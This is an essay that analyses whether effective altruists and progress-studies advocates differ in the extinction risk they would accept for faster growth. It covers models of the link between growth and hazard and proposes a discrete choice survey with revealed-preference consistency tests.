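A social movement's preferences about risk are as hard to infer as an AI executive's, because people join movements for their beliefs about the world as well as for their values. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible, and many of its members work on reducing existential risk. Progress studies is a movement to understand scientific, technological and economic progress and keep it going. Tyler Cowen, who put the double-or-nothing bet to Bankman-Fried, and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison named it in 2019. Effective altruists worry about dangerous technologies and progress advocates want new technologies sooner, but this difference would show that progress advocates would accept more extinction risk for growth only if both movements had the same beliefs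 about the risk and about how growth affects it.

### The exchanges of 2021 and 2024

Max Daniel's *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (2021) summarises the two outlooks in a way he called somewhat cartoonish. Both sides think the Industrial Revolution did people enormous good. Progress advocates worry most that growth is running out, since science seems to be slowing down and ideas are getting harder to find. Effective altruists count the hydrogen bomb as a turning point too, and they are more afraid that people will mismanage progress than that it will stop. Many of them expect AI to speed up progress anyway.

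Jason Crawford, who founded The Roots of Progress, replied that Daniel's summary was a good characterisation. But Daniel had warned that it left out both possible differences in ethics and the reasons some progress advocates think existential risk is much lower. Without those, the summary can't show which movement would accept more risk.

A few days later Crawford (2021), in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, pictured humanity in a car on the highway of progress. Both movements would rather go faster as long as the car doesn't crash. People who worry about existential risk want a better grip on the steering wheel before the car accelerates. Progress advocates think the car is already slowing down, and treat steering as secondary. The analogy doesn't imply that progress advocates would mind a crash any less.

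The debate was still friendly three years later. In Collier and Crawford (2024), *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, spoke for effective altruism, although she is not a longtermist. Crawford argued that effective altruists tend to see progress as almost unstoppable, while progress advocates see it as fragile. People who would accept the same risk for the same growth could disagree because of this difference alone. Those who think growth could easily stop have more reason to resist every delay than those who think it will continue anyway and that caution therefore loses them little.

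People can also want the same technology for different reasons. Collier recalled discussing far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air, with friends who wanted it as a defence against engineered pandemics. She told them that progress advocates would probably like it because ordinary respiratory diseases make workers less productive. About two days later, Crawford made that same argument in a tweet.

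### Ten thousand years or ten million

Crawford asked effective altruists whether any sacrifice is too great for any reduction in existential risk. He argued that if faster progress could end poverty a century earlier, failing to speed up would itself be close to a global catastrophe. He suspected them of falling for "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which someone gives up something real for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

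One commenter replied that the movement has no uniform answer, and the other replies support this. One person considered an existential catastrophe at least 1,000 times as bad as a global catastrophe from which humanity was sure to recover. Another would not support arbitrarily large sacrifices by the current generation for tiny reductions in risk.

Bostrom calculated that reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Crawford noticed that a reduction of 0.001% should then be worth 10,000 years, and offered this as an example of Pascal's mugging. *All of jasoncrawford's Comments + Replies* shows that the pseudonymous blogger AppliedDivinityStudies accepted this trade "in the abstract". Another commenter would not accept a delay of 10 million years for the same 0.001%, and pointed out that everyone now alive would die before they could enjoy the longer lives that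 advanced technology might bring.

These answers may look like opposites, but they are compatible. Each one only puts a limit on a person's exchange rate:

- Accepting 10,000 years for 0.001% implies a rate of at least 10 million years per percentage point.
- Refusing 10 million years for 0.001% implies a rate below 10 billion years per percentage point.

Someone whose rate was 100 million years per point would give both answers. Even Bostrom's utilitarian would refuse the second trade, because the delay is a thousand times longer than he would accept. The commenter's refusal therefore doesn't show that their rate is lower than AppliedDivinityStudies's. It may well be much lower, since a person who minds the deaths of people now alive might refuse a delay of a few decades.

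The acceptance is also less informative than it sounds. AppliedDivinityStudies added that it is very hard in practice to know what a 0.001% reduction looks like. Someone asking for a billion dollars could probably make a convincing case for at least a 0.001% chance of success. Over 10,000 years of waiting, an annual risk of just one in a billion would cancel the whole benefit.

### Same preferences, different choices

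Suppose Ruth and Omar would each accept up to a 5% risk of extinction for a tenfold rise in everyone's income, and a new technology would bring that rise. Ruth supports the technology because she thinks the risk is 1%, while Omar opposes it because he thinks the risk is 20%.

Ruth and Omar have the same indifference curve, but an observer might conclude that Ruth accepts more risk. The mistake can be worse with two more people.

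| | Highest risk she or he would accept | Estimate of the risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5% | 1% | Supports |
| Omar | 5% | 20% | Opposes |
| Vera | 2% | 1% | Supports |
| Leo | 15% | 20% | Opposes |

Vera supports the technology and Leo opposes it, even though Leo would accept more than seven times as much risk. Likewise, the members of a movement that campaigns for faster growth could be more cautious than its opponents.

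The two movements do seem to hold different beliefs about the risk, as Daniel noted, but progress advocates don't always state theirs. Crawford told Collier that progress advocates are more likely to invoke Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can quantify, and to refuse to estimate the probability of doom from AI. Collier replied that predicting the next few decades of AI is difficult but not impossible. If Ruth supported the technology but refused to estimate the risk, nobody could tell from her choice how much risk she would accept.

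Crawford accepted, for the sake of argument, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of extinction this century. He still wanted to know which path would lower that risk and what we would give up by taking it. This is reasonable, because if the risk is one in six whether or not growth speeds up, even a very cautious person has no reason to prefer slower growth.

Some of the disagreement is about how much people can affect existential risk and economic growth. One commenter under Crawford's post guessed that the AI safety community could reduce existential risk by about three percentage points. Crawford thought it much more obvious that people could raise yearly GDP growth by one or two percentage points than that they could prevent an AI catastrophe. Someone replied that safety work could plausibly be ten times as likely as growth work to prove to be focused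 on the wrong things, but that a factor of 1,000 would be indefensible.

Much of the remaining debate is about where additional money should go. One commenter argued that the world already spends about 2% of its GDP on research and development, while hardly anyone works on existential risk. The same commenter's best guess was that faster technological progress is good overall. Another would spend all of a budget of millions of dollars on existential risk, but not all of a budget of trillions. A donor could therefore give everything to risk reduction because so few others do, and still be willing to accept considerable risk for faster growth.

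### When faster growth is also safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner examine the idea that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that ends either in lasting safety or in extinction. If it is, whether faster growth trades off against safety depends on where the danger comes from.

In the simplest case, the hazard rate depends only on which technologies exist. Suppose that at 2% growth humanity needs 100 years to get from the first dangerous technologies to the ones that make the world safe, and that the hazard in between is 0.1% a year. The total risk is 9.5%. At 4% growth, the transition takes about 50 years and the total risk is 4.9%, so even someone who gives survival absolute priority would choose 4%. If growth stopped halfway, the hazard would continue indefinitely and eventually cause extinction.

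But the benefit may take a long time to appear. Suppose that at 2% growth the dangerous technologies are still 50 years away. Doubling the growth rate brings them forward by 25 years, so the risk over the next 50 years rises from zero to 2.5%, even though the total risk falls from 9.5% to 4.9%. Someone who cares only about the next 50 years therefore faces a tradeoff between growth and safety. In this example, concern for all future generations removes that tradeoff and is a reason to speed up.

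In the next version of the model, society can give up some of its consumption for safety. Growiec and Prettner write the hazard rate in their own notation as

m = m̃ · C^ε · x^β.

Here C is consumption, which grows as technology improves, and x is the share of output that people consume rather than give up for safety. The constant m̃ sets the overall level of the hazard, while ε and β determine how strongly it responds to C and x, respectively. If β is 2, for example, lowering x from 100% to 90% cuts the hazard by 19% at the same level of consumption.

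Richer people have more reason to make this sacrifice. With γ = 2 in Jones's formula, doubling everyone's income more than doubles the share of it worth giving up for the same reduction in risk. The hazard rate may therefore rise while people are poor and spend little on safety, then fall once they can afford to spend more. If so, growth brings the safer stage closer. If people never spend more on safety, the hazard rate rises with consumption under the same formula.

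The last version adds transition risk, which comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. A laboratory that rushes an experiment may cause a disaster that a slower laboratory would have avoided. Suppose this hazard rises with the square of the growth rate, from 0.01% a year at 2% growth to 0.04% at 4%, and is added to the constant 0.1%.

| Growth per year | Length of the dangerous period | Hazard per year | Total risk |
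|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 years | 0.10% | 18.5% |
| 2% | 100 years | 0.11% | 10.4% |
| 4% | 50 years | 0.14% | 6.8% |
| 6% | 33 years | 0.19% | 6.1% |
| 10% | 20 years | 0.35% | 6.8% |
| 30% | 7 years | 2.35% | 14.5% |

The total risk is lowest at a growth rate of about 6.3%. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer, so there is no tradeoff. Above it, every extra percentage point of growth adds risk, and a person's choice could reveal how much risk she would accept only in that range. If transition risk rose only in proportion to the growth rate, each discovery would be equally dangerous at any speed, and faster growth would always be safer.

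Nobody knows where the turning point is, or whether there is one. Two people with the same preferences would disagree about moving from 2% growth to 4% if one put the turning point at 1% and the other at 10%. In a simulation by a commenter on Crawford's post, projects varied in quality, and bad ones could do more harm than good ones could do good. Raising their average quality by a tenth of a standard deviation was enough to change the expected effect of progress from mildly bad to mildly good.

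In the model, all technologies speed up together, but many effective altruists want to speed up some and slow down others. One commenter thought that energy, agriculture and most of medicine matter comparatively little for existential risk, but saw a good case for delaying the research that does most to make bioweapons possible. Crawford agrees that people can and should steer technology like this, but complains that its advocates mostly recommend it in the abstract and rarely work out what to do in a specific field.

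The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the time of perils will end. He objected to the 2020 version of Aschenbrenner's model because it treats consumption as the source of danger, while people who expect a catastrophe this century mostly fear particular technologies, such as AI and engineered pathogens. The basic version of the later model answers part of this objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology. But faster growth can reduce the total risk only if the hazard eventually falls close to zero, and there may be dangers that no amount of money can remove.

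Thorstad also argues, as *The Paradox of Doom* does, that a permanently high risk makes safety less valuable. Let r be the risk of extinction in every century and v the value of a century. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.01 × v/r. With r at 20%, that is five years' worth of value. Bostrom, who assumed a billion good years after the danger, valued the same reduction at 10 million years.

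### How long civilisation will last

Cowen reaches a similar conclusion by assuming a shorter future. According to a commenter on Daniel's post, he said in a talk at Stanford that advanced civilisation would probably last another 600 or 700 years. He later said 700 or 800 in an interview, and called the estimate half joking and half serious. If civilisation has 700 years left, then by Bostrom's formula, cutting risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of seven years.

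A short future also leaves less time for growth to reach physical limits. Daniel calculates that over 500 years, 3% growth doubles income 21 times and 2% growth doubles it 14 times, so people end up roughly 100 times richer at the higher rate. The risk this would justify depends on the curvature of utility. With Jones's utility functions and equal weight on each of the 500 years, the extra point of growth would justify an immediate extinction risk of about 18% if γ is 1, but only 0.5% if γ is 2. Cowen's horizon therefore makes growth the priority only if people keep gaining a good deal from extra income after they are already very rich.

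Daniel thinks the growth rate hardly matters over much longer periods. If today's growth continued for 10,000 years, the economy would be about 10²⁰⁰ times as large, but our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Growth would have to slow long before then, so a higher rate now would only mean reaching the limits sooner. Crawford found this interesting but didn't trust himself to extrapolate so far. He suggested that value might come from how people arrange matter, not from how much of it they have. He also asked whether we should give the distant future less weight because we know so little about it.

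Cowen's estimate is a belief, so it can't show that he minds extinction less than Bostrom does. It also isn't the whole movement's view, since Crawford wants civilisation to last for millions or billions of years. Peter Hartree, another commenter, reports that Cowen agrees the world should spend more on reducing existential risk. In Hartree's reading, Cowen sees stagnation as an immediate political danger. If so, he may favour growth partly because he thinks it makes catastrophe less likely.

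### Living people and temperament

The best evidence of a real difference in preferences is Crawford's account of his own. He wrote in the comments under his post that he was more sympathetic to the person-affecting view than to Bostrom's total view, and that this might be why he leaned towards speed. Under Daniel's post, he wrote that he was more interested in actual lives than in potential ones, although he gave those some value. He dislikes the idea that people today should suffer for theoretical future people, and calls the problem a paradox he hasn't resolved.

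Views like these can greatly change how much extinction risk a person accepts for faster growth. In the earlier example, giving heavy weight to future generations cut the acceptable risk for one more point of growth from 3.8% to 0.4%. If Crawford is near 3.8% and a typical longtermist is near 0.4%, Crawford would accept about ten times as much risk even if they agreed on every fact.

Crawford's values also seem fairly steady. In 2021 he described his philosophy as a kind of enlightened egoism rather than altruism, and in 2024 he told Collier much the same, adding that he wants progress for everyone he cares about, now or in the future. But he could hold to this principle while changing his mind about how much extinction risk to accept for more growth, and he never said how much he would accept.

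He did say that indefinite lifespans for everyone might change his mind, because he would then probably give the future significantly more weight. His preferences would not have to change for him to do so. In Bostrom's calculation, avoiding one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of about five months for people with 40 years left. It would be worth about 14 years if they already had 1,400 years left, because they would lose much less by waiting.

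Caring mainly about living people doesn't always favour faster progress, either. One commenter who had studied both causes estimated that, per unit of effort, reducing the risks from AI and biotechnology does more for people now alive than promoting growth does. Daniel said he might well put existential risk first even if he considered only the near future, because he thinks the risk this century is so high. A progress advocate who shared their estimates could decide to prioritise reducing risk without changing her values.

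Daniel raised a further difficulty for anyone who is unsure of her values. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to a moral view on which a decision affects a quintillion lives, and a 99% chance to one on which it affects a trillion. If she weights the number of lives by each view's probability, the first view counts about 10,000 times as much as the second and determines her choice. If she instead treats the two views as parties to a negotiation, the second keeps some influence. Her exchange rate between extinction risk and growth therefore depends on which method she uses, even if her confidence in each view stays the same.

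Temperament might also make progress advocates bolder. Hartree guessed that more leading figures in progress studies than in effective altruism have ridden a motorbike, but Hartree knew the progress movement less well. Motorcyclists also risk mainly their own lives, so riding is weak evidence of the risk they would accept for humanity. Crawford told Collier that effective altruists worry about what could go wrong with a new technology, while progress advocates are excited about what could go right. He suspected that rational argument would hardly change this difference, though he called his description a massive oversimplification.

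Even if the two movements really differ in temperament, they might not differ in preferences. In the experiments on nuclear power and food preservatives, a favourable description of a technology's benefits made people think it was less risky. Excitement about AI could likewise make its risks seem smaller. An enthusiast might then estimate a 1% risk where a worrier estimates 20%, and like Ruth and Omar, the two would make opposite choices despite having the same limit.

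Crawford may well accept more risk than many longtermists, but that doesn't show that the progress movement accepts more than effective altruism does. He says that progress advocates have no single moral framework and that he speaks only for himself. Effective altruists also differ. Collier is not a longtermist, and one commenter who prioritises existential risk also takes seriously several other moral views that strongly favour progress. To compare the movements, someone would have to ask a sample of people from each about the same combinations of growth and risk.

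### How much risk a delay to AI would remove

The dispute over the pace of AI continued in 2026, when Bostrom published his calculations on when to launch superintelligence and Haggstrom attacked the case for speeding up. A proposal to delay AI can reveal an exchange rate only if its proponent says how much risk the delay would remove. Collier and Crawford did not discuss amounts. Crawford favoured thorough testing before release and opposed agencies that could approve or reject AI systems, while Collier was open to any policy that fitted the actual risks.

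Some people who argue about delay online give numbers. One of them thought that a well-timed pause of five years or less could halve the risk, and put his overall exchange rate at about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk per year of delay, which makes one percentage point worth ten years. This is far less extreme than AppliedDivinityStudies's answer, although both are on the cautious side of the debate.

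| | Delay that one percentage point of risk would justify |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's calculation for people now alive | About 5 months |
| Australians who support a ten-year delay | At least 2.2 years |
| The online supporter of a pause | About 10 years |
| AppliedDivinityStudies, in the abstract | At least 10 million years |

Another participant believed that delaying AI by five years would reduce existential risk by about ten percentage points. If that is right, most of these differences in preference hardly affect whether the delay is worthwhile. The reduction would justify waiting a century at ten years per point, and ten years at one year per point. The five-year delay is slightly too long only at Bostrom's rate for people now alive, which makes ten points worth about four years.

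If the same five-year delay would remove only a tenth of a point, even the online supporter of a pause should reject it, because at ten years per point that reduction is worth one year of waiting. He and Bostrom would then both go ahead, although his rate is about 24 times Bostrom's rate for people now alive. Only someone with a rate above 50 years per point would still want to wait.

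## A study that would test for a stable tradeoff

Bostrom's five months came from a formula, the Australians' 2.2 years from a poll, and AppliedDivinityStudies's 10 million years from a blog comment. None of them shows whether one person would give the same answer twice. To test this, the study proposed below would offer the same people many choices between futures with stated levels of growth and extinction risk, varying the wording, the starting point and the occasion.

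### Futures with stated growth and stated risk

The respondent sees two possible futures. In one, everyone's income grows by 2% a year for fifty years, and there is a 1% chance that humanity dies out. In the other, income grows by 3% a year over the same period, and the chance of extinction is 4%. After fifty years, growth is 2% in both. Life expectancy and any later danger are also the same in both. If extinction happens, it happens in the first year. This timing is artificial, but it means that one number describes the whole risk and that nobody enjoys decades of growth before extinction.

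The researcher doesn't name a technology, because people who like or dislike AI would answer using their own estimates of its danger. The researcher asks respondents to take the numbers as given, and afterwards asks how likely they thought extinction was in each future. The researcher should analyse the data both with and without people who didn't believe the stated risks.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* lists exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate compound growth, among the reasons people don't engage with warnings about extinction. The same bias would make 3% growth look hardly better than 2%, so the screen shows incomes as well as rates. Someone who earns $40,000 today would earn about $108,000 after fifty years at 2% and $175,000 at 3%. The screen shows the risk as coloured dots in a grid of 10,000.

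Growth ranges from zero to 8%, and risk ranges from 0.01%, shown as a single dot, to 30%. The upper limit is about the most risk that Jones's planner with γ = 2 would accept for a singularity and longer lives. One extra question describes in words a risk of one in a billion. It is included because Bostrom's utilitarian would accept that risk for an extra percentage point of growth, while someone who gives survival absolute priority would not.

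Before choosing, respondents look at a grid with 400 coloured dots and say in how many of 100 such worlds humanity would survive. Anyone who doesn't answer 96 gets an explanation and another try. Later, they see a pair in which one future is both richer and safer than the other. Someone who chooses the poorer and more dangerous future may have made a mistake, but they may also dislike growth or not think extinction would be bad. The researcher should ask why before excluding anyone.

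Respondents can also answer "equally good" or "I cannot compare them". After either answer, the researcher cuts the risk in the slower future from 1% to 0.9% and asks again. If the respondent still can't choose, there may be a range of combinations of risk and growth that she can't rank, as in Chang's small-improvement argument, or she may not care about a reduction that small. Cutting the risk further until she chooses would show how wide the range is.

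### Estimating the exchange rate

Economists call this method a discrete choice experiment. People choose between options whose features vary, and the researcher infers how much weight they give to each feature. Suppose a future with growth of g% and an extinction risk of r% has the score

V = a·g − b·r,

where a is the weight on a percentage point of growth and b is the weight on a point of risk. People don't always choose the future with the higher score, because they get distracted or change their minds. In the logit model, the chance that someone chooses future B over future A is

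P(B) = e^(V_B) / (e^(V_A) + e^(V_B)).

TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a chapter for travel forecasters, gives the same formula for any number of options. When the scores are equal, P(B) is 50%. The exchange rate is a/b, because a/b points of risk cancel one point of growth. Lecture slides in NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling* (2014) likewise calculate willingness to pay for a feature as a ratio of two weights.

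For example, let A have 2% growth and a 1% risk, and let B have 3% growth and a higher risk. When B's risk is 2%, 57.4% of people choose B. When it is 5%, 35.4% do. In the logit model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing B equals V_B − V_A, so

a − b = ln(0.574/0.426) = 0.3

a − 4b = ln(0.354/0.646) = −0.6.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives b = 0.3, so a = 0.6. The exchange rate is two points of risk for one point of growth, and people would split evenly if B's risk were 3%. A real study would use many more combinations, and a computer would search for the weights that make the observed choices most likely.

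Less attentive respondents might choose B 52.5% and 45% of the time. Both weights would then be a third as large, at 0.2 and 0.1, but the exchange rate would still be two. Carelessness that adds the same amount of noise to every choice therefore doesn't bias the exchange rate.

A linear score is adequate only over a narrow range. Under expected utility, combinations with the same value of (1 − p)V(g), and therefore of ln(1 − p) + ln V(g), are equally good. So the researcher can replace r with ln(1 − p) in the score and give each growth rate its own weight, which lets the indifference curve bend.

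The bigger problem is that the calculation produces a rate even if no respondent has one. If half the respondents would accept 0.5 percentage points of risk and the rest would accept 10, the pooled rate doesn't describe any of them. Estimating a separate rate for each person solves that, but even someone who answers at random will have an estimated rate. The researcher therefore also needs to test whether any single ranking of the options could explain a person's answers.

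### Testing whether one ranking fits all the answers

*Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (Choi, Fisman and colleagues, 2007) describes a suitable test, applied there to choices about money. People picked a point on a line to divide tokens between two accounts, only one of which, drawn at random, would pay out. In the proposed study, each line would run from a safe, slow-growing future to a risky, fast-growing one, and its slope would determine how much the chance of survival falls for each extra point of growth.

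Let x be the number of percentage points by which the chance of survival exceeds 90%, and consider two menus:

- Expensive growth: 2g + x ≤ 8, so each point of growth costs two points of survival.
- Cheap growth: g + 2x ≤ 8, so each point of growth costs half a point of survival.

Suppose a person has 8 units to divide between growth and survival. When each percentage point of growth takes 2 units and each point of survival above 90% takes 1, she picks 3% growth and 92% survival. She could have had 2% growth and 94% survival, which is better than 2% growth and 93% survival, so she seems to prefer 3% growth and 92% survival to 2% growth and 93% survival. When the rates are swapped, she picks 2% growth and 93% survival. She could then have had 4% growth and 92% survival, which is better than 3% growth and 92% survival, so this choice implies the opposite preference. No stable ranking that values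 more of both growth and survival fits the two choices.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions like this one, including those that involve a chain of choices. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a person's choices satisfy GARP, some well-behaved utility function explains all of them. Her answers are then consistent with a set of indifference curves.

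Most people contradict themselves at least once, so economists use Afriat's index to measure how badly. It is based on how much the menus would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. In the example, each rejected combination used 7 of the 8 available units. If both menus shrank to seven-eighths of their size, the rejected combinations would only just fit, and the contradiction would disappear. The index is therefore 7/8, or 0.875, compared with 1 for a perfectly consistent person.

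In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues repeated the money experiment online with a broad sample of Dutch adults. The two experiments provide a benchmark for choices about extinction.

| Who chose | Number of people | Choices per person | Average index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley students and staff | 93 | 50 | 0.954 |
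| Dutch adults | 1,182 | 25 | 0.881 |
| Simulated people choosing at random | 25,000 | 50 | 0.60 |

Sixty of the 93 people at Berkeley scored above 0.95, a common but arbitrary threshold, and none of the simulated random choosers did. With fewer questions, the test is much easier to pass by luck. In the Berkeley simulations, 14% of random choosers scored above 0.95 with 25 choices and 37% with ten. The proposed study should therefore use about 50 menus, half in each of two sessions.

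A high score doesn't guarantee thoughtful answers. In the Dutch experiment, 29 people put nearly everything into the same account every time, which is perfectly consistent but makes little sense when both accounts are equally likely to pay. Someone who always moves the pointer to the left out of boredom would also score 1. If the safe end of the line varies between left and right, the researcher can distinguish this bored participant from someone who always wants the safest future.

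People also differ in how carefully they answer questions of any kind. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) applies GARP to both a risk experiment and the monthly supermarket purchases of 1,055 consumers. Respondents in the proposed study could also complete some menus about money. If a person scores 0.95 on money and 0.70 on extinction, general carelessness is a poor explanation for her inconsistency about extinction.

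### Repeating and changing the questions

Respondents return after six weeks. Some get the same questions, which shows how much answers vary when the survey doesn't change. The researcher randomly assigns the others to one of three changes and compares their answers with that baseline.

| What changes | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A 96% chance that humanity survives | A 4% chance that everyone dies |
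| Starting point | The world is heading for the slow, safe future and could switch to the fast one | The world is heading for the fast, risky future and could switch to the slow one |
| Size of the risks | Faster growth adds between 0.1 and 1 point of risk | Faster growth adds between 1 and 10 points of risk |

A person's limit is the most extra extinction risk she would accept for one more percentage point of growth. If her limit is two percentage points of risk, she should accept every risk in the version with small risks and stop at two points in the version with large ones. If she stops at half a point in one version and five points in the other, she is probably basing her limit on the risks she was shown. Changing the starting point tests for an endowment effect, which would make a person seem more cautious when the world starts out safe.

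People who remember their earlier answers may repeat them to seem consistent. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that real and hypothetical answers differ less when the same people give both, possibly for this reason. The researcher should therefore also compare people who got different versions in the first session, when nobody had an earlier answer to remember.

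Another test is to merge each person's answers from both sessions. Suppose a participant chose 3% growth and 92% survival in March, from a menu where each extra point of growth lowered survival a lot. In April, she chose 2% growth and 93% survival from a menu where it lowered survival only a little. Her answers could be consistent within each session, but these two choices would contradict each other.

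At the end of each session, the researcher shows respondents their contradictions and lets them revise their answers. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball did this with 596 Cornell students who had made hypothetical choices about retirement investments. The students' revised choices were more consistent with almost every axiom the researchers tested. That leaves open whether the students discovered what they wanted or only made their answers more consistent. With a second session in April, the researcher can check whether a person's revised answers from March predict her first April answers better than her unrevised March answers do. If they do, reconsidering probably helped her find a preference she already had.

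### What each hypothesis predicts

Four hypotheses about how a person thinks make different predictions.

| Hypothesis | Consistency within a session | When the risks are ten times larger | Merged answers from both sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable curve | About as high as for money | Her limit stays the same | Still consistent |
| Coherent arbitrariness | About as high as for money | Her limit rises, perhaps tenfold | Much less consistent |
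| Absolute priority for survival | Perfect | She refuses every added risk | Still perfect |
| No preference | Close to random | Her limit shows no pattern | Close to random |

A survey with a single session couldn't distinguish someone with a stable tradeoff from someone whose first answer was arbitrary and whose later answers were consistent with it. Even if a person demands more growth for more risk within each session, changing the wording or starting point may also change the most risk she will accept for a given amount of growth.

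Someone who gives survival absolute priority passes every consistency test, because always choosing the safest future is consistent with placing a very high value on survival. She should also choose faster growth whenever the risks are equal, and refuse it if it adds even a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. Someone who refuses for another reason, such as distrust of the survey, might turn down faster growth even when it adds no risk. The researcher should still ask people why they refused, since someone who accepts growth at equal risk may refuse the one-in-a-billion risk only because she can't imagine a probability that small.

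These hypotheses apply to individuals, so the same population could include people of all four kinds. Stability is also a matter of degree. If a person's limit moves from two points to three when the wording changes, her preference is more stable than if it moves to 20, but even the smaller change might affect whether she supports a policy. The researcher should publish a definition of "stable" before collecting the data. Otherwise, a researcher who wants to find stable preferences could choose a generous definition afterwards. The definition could, for example, require a person's limit to stay within a factor of two in every version.

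### Comparing effective altruists with progress advocates

To compare the two movements, the researcher would measure their members' exchange rates by giving everyone the same choices with the same stated risks. After making these choices, the members would say how likely they think extinction is, how much risk AI adds, and whether faster growth makes the world safer or more dangerous.

With both sets of answers, the researcher can work out how much of a disagreement comes from beliefs. Suppose a technology would add one percentage point to growth. A typical progress advocate would accept up to 4% extinction risk for this and believes the technology carries a 1% risk. A typical effective altruist would accept up to 2% and believes the risk is 10%. The progress advocate supports the technology and the effective altruist opposes it. If they swapped beliefs but kept their preferences, they would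 swap sides, so the disagreement comes from their beliefs, even though the progress advocate accepts twice as much risk. If the effective altruist's limit were 0.5%, she would oppose the technology even if she agreed that the risk was only 1%.

Recruiting a fair sample would be difficult because neither movement has a complete list of members. Conferences, newsletters and online forums attract the most committed people. Some people belong to both movements, and leaders may think differently from ordinary members. The best a researcher could do is recruit through several channels, ask people how strongly they identify with each movement, and report results for each channel separately.

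The researcher would also need to account for age, income and education. In the Dutch experiment, older people's consistency scores averaged about 5 percentage points lower than young people's, and people with low incomes scored about 3 points lower than people with high incomes. The movements could therefore differ in consistency because their members differ in age or income. It would help to compare each member with someone from the general public of similar age, income and education.

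Members may also give the answer they think a loyal member should give. An effective altruist who recognises the purpose of the study might refuse every added risk, and a progress advocate might accept risks that privately frighten her. Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment in which people deliberately misrepresented their preferences to influence a policy. Anonymity would reduce the temptation but not remove it, because people can also want to see themselves as loyal.

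The researcher could estimate how much loyalty matters by asking a random half of respondents about their movement before the choices and the other half afterwards. If effective altruists become more cautious and progress advocates become bolder when the question comes first, part of the apparent difference between them comes from showing loyalty to their movement. If the order makes no difference, loyalty could still affect both halves equally, because respondents recruited through a movement's newsletter already know why they were invited.

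### Choices that cannot come true

In the money experiments, researchers paid people according to one of their choices, drawn at random. Researchers can't do this with extinction, so the choices would have to be imaginary. Economists call the resulting error hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say in an imaginary choice and what they do in a more realistic one.

Haghani and colleagues reviewed more than 50 articles that measured this bias in discrete choice experiments. Seven of ten health studies found little or no bias, but 11 of 18 consumer studies and nearly all the transport studies found strong evidence of it. The direction of the bias also varies. People usually overstate what they would pay for something, but in one experiment on unexpected waiting, participants valued their time only 70% as highly in hypothetical choices as in real ones.

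In many of the studies in the review, people overstated how likely they were to buy a product but not the rate at which they would trade one feature for another. For example, shoppers overstated how likely they were to buy a steak, but the extra amount they said they would pay for a better one showed no significant bias. If the same is true of extinction risk, the exchange rate people give between risk and growth would be more trustworthy than the share who say they would accept any added risk.

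But extinction is also a moral subject, and bias seems to be worse on moral subjects. Haghani and colleagues describe two experiments in which people overstated the value they placed on contributions to a wildlife campaign but not on a voucher for themselves. The researchers who ran the experiments suggested that people enjoy seeing themselves as good. A respondent who sees herself as a protector of humanity may refuse a 1% risk in a survey even though she would vote for a policy that carries it.

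Penn and Hu's meta-analysis of 131 studies, *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018), found that the bias is smaller in choice experiments and when researchers warn people about it beforehand, ask how certain they are of each answer, or persuade them that the results could affect policy. A survey about extinction could use all of these techniques, but telling committed members of a movement that their answers could affect policy also gives them a reason to exaggerate.

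Hypothetical choices can also make answers more erratic. *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* (Fitzgerald, 2024) includes evidence from a survey of 31 studies, nearly all of which found that real stakes brought results closer to what theory predicted. People might therefore score lower than the Berkeley and Dutch participants only because nothing was at stake. The menus about money should be hypothetical too, so that each person's two consistency scores are comparable.

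Fitzgerald also distinguishes between bias in people's average answer and bias in the effect of changing the question. Hypothetical stakes affected the typical answer in 26 of 36 studies from an earlier review, but this doesn't show how they would affect the difference between answers to two versions of a question. Suppose people say they would accept two points of risk whether the question is worded in terms of survival or death, but in a real choice would accept one point under both wordings. The survey would mismeasure their exchange rate but correctly show that the wording doesn't matter. If in a real choice they would accept one point under the survival wording and three under the death wording, the survey would measure the average correctly but miss that their preferences are unstable.

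A researcher could add a choice with real money by giving each respondent $20 to divide between a charity that works to prevent extinction and one that promotes economic growth. Their choices would again depend partly on how effective they think each charity is. Someone who thinks the first charity achieves nothing would give everything to the second, even if she would accept almost no extinction risk in exchange for growth.
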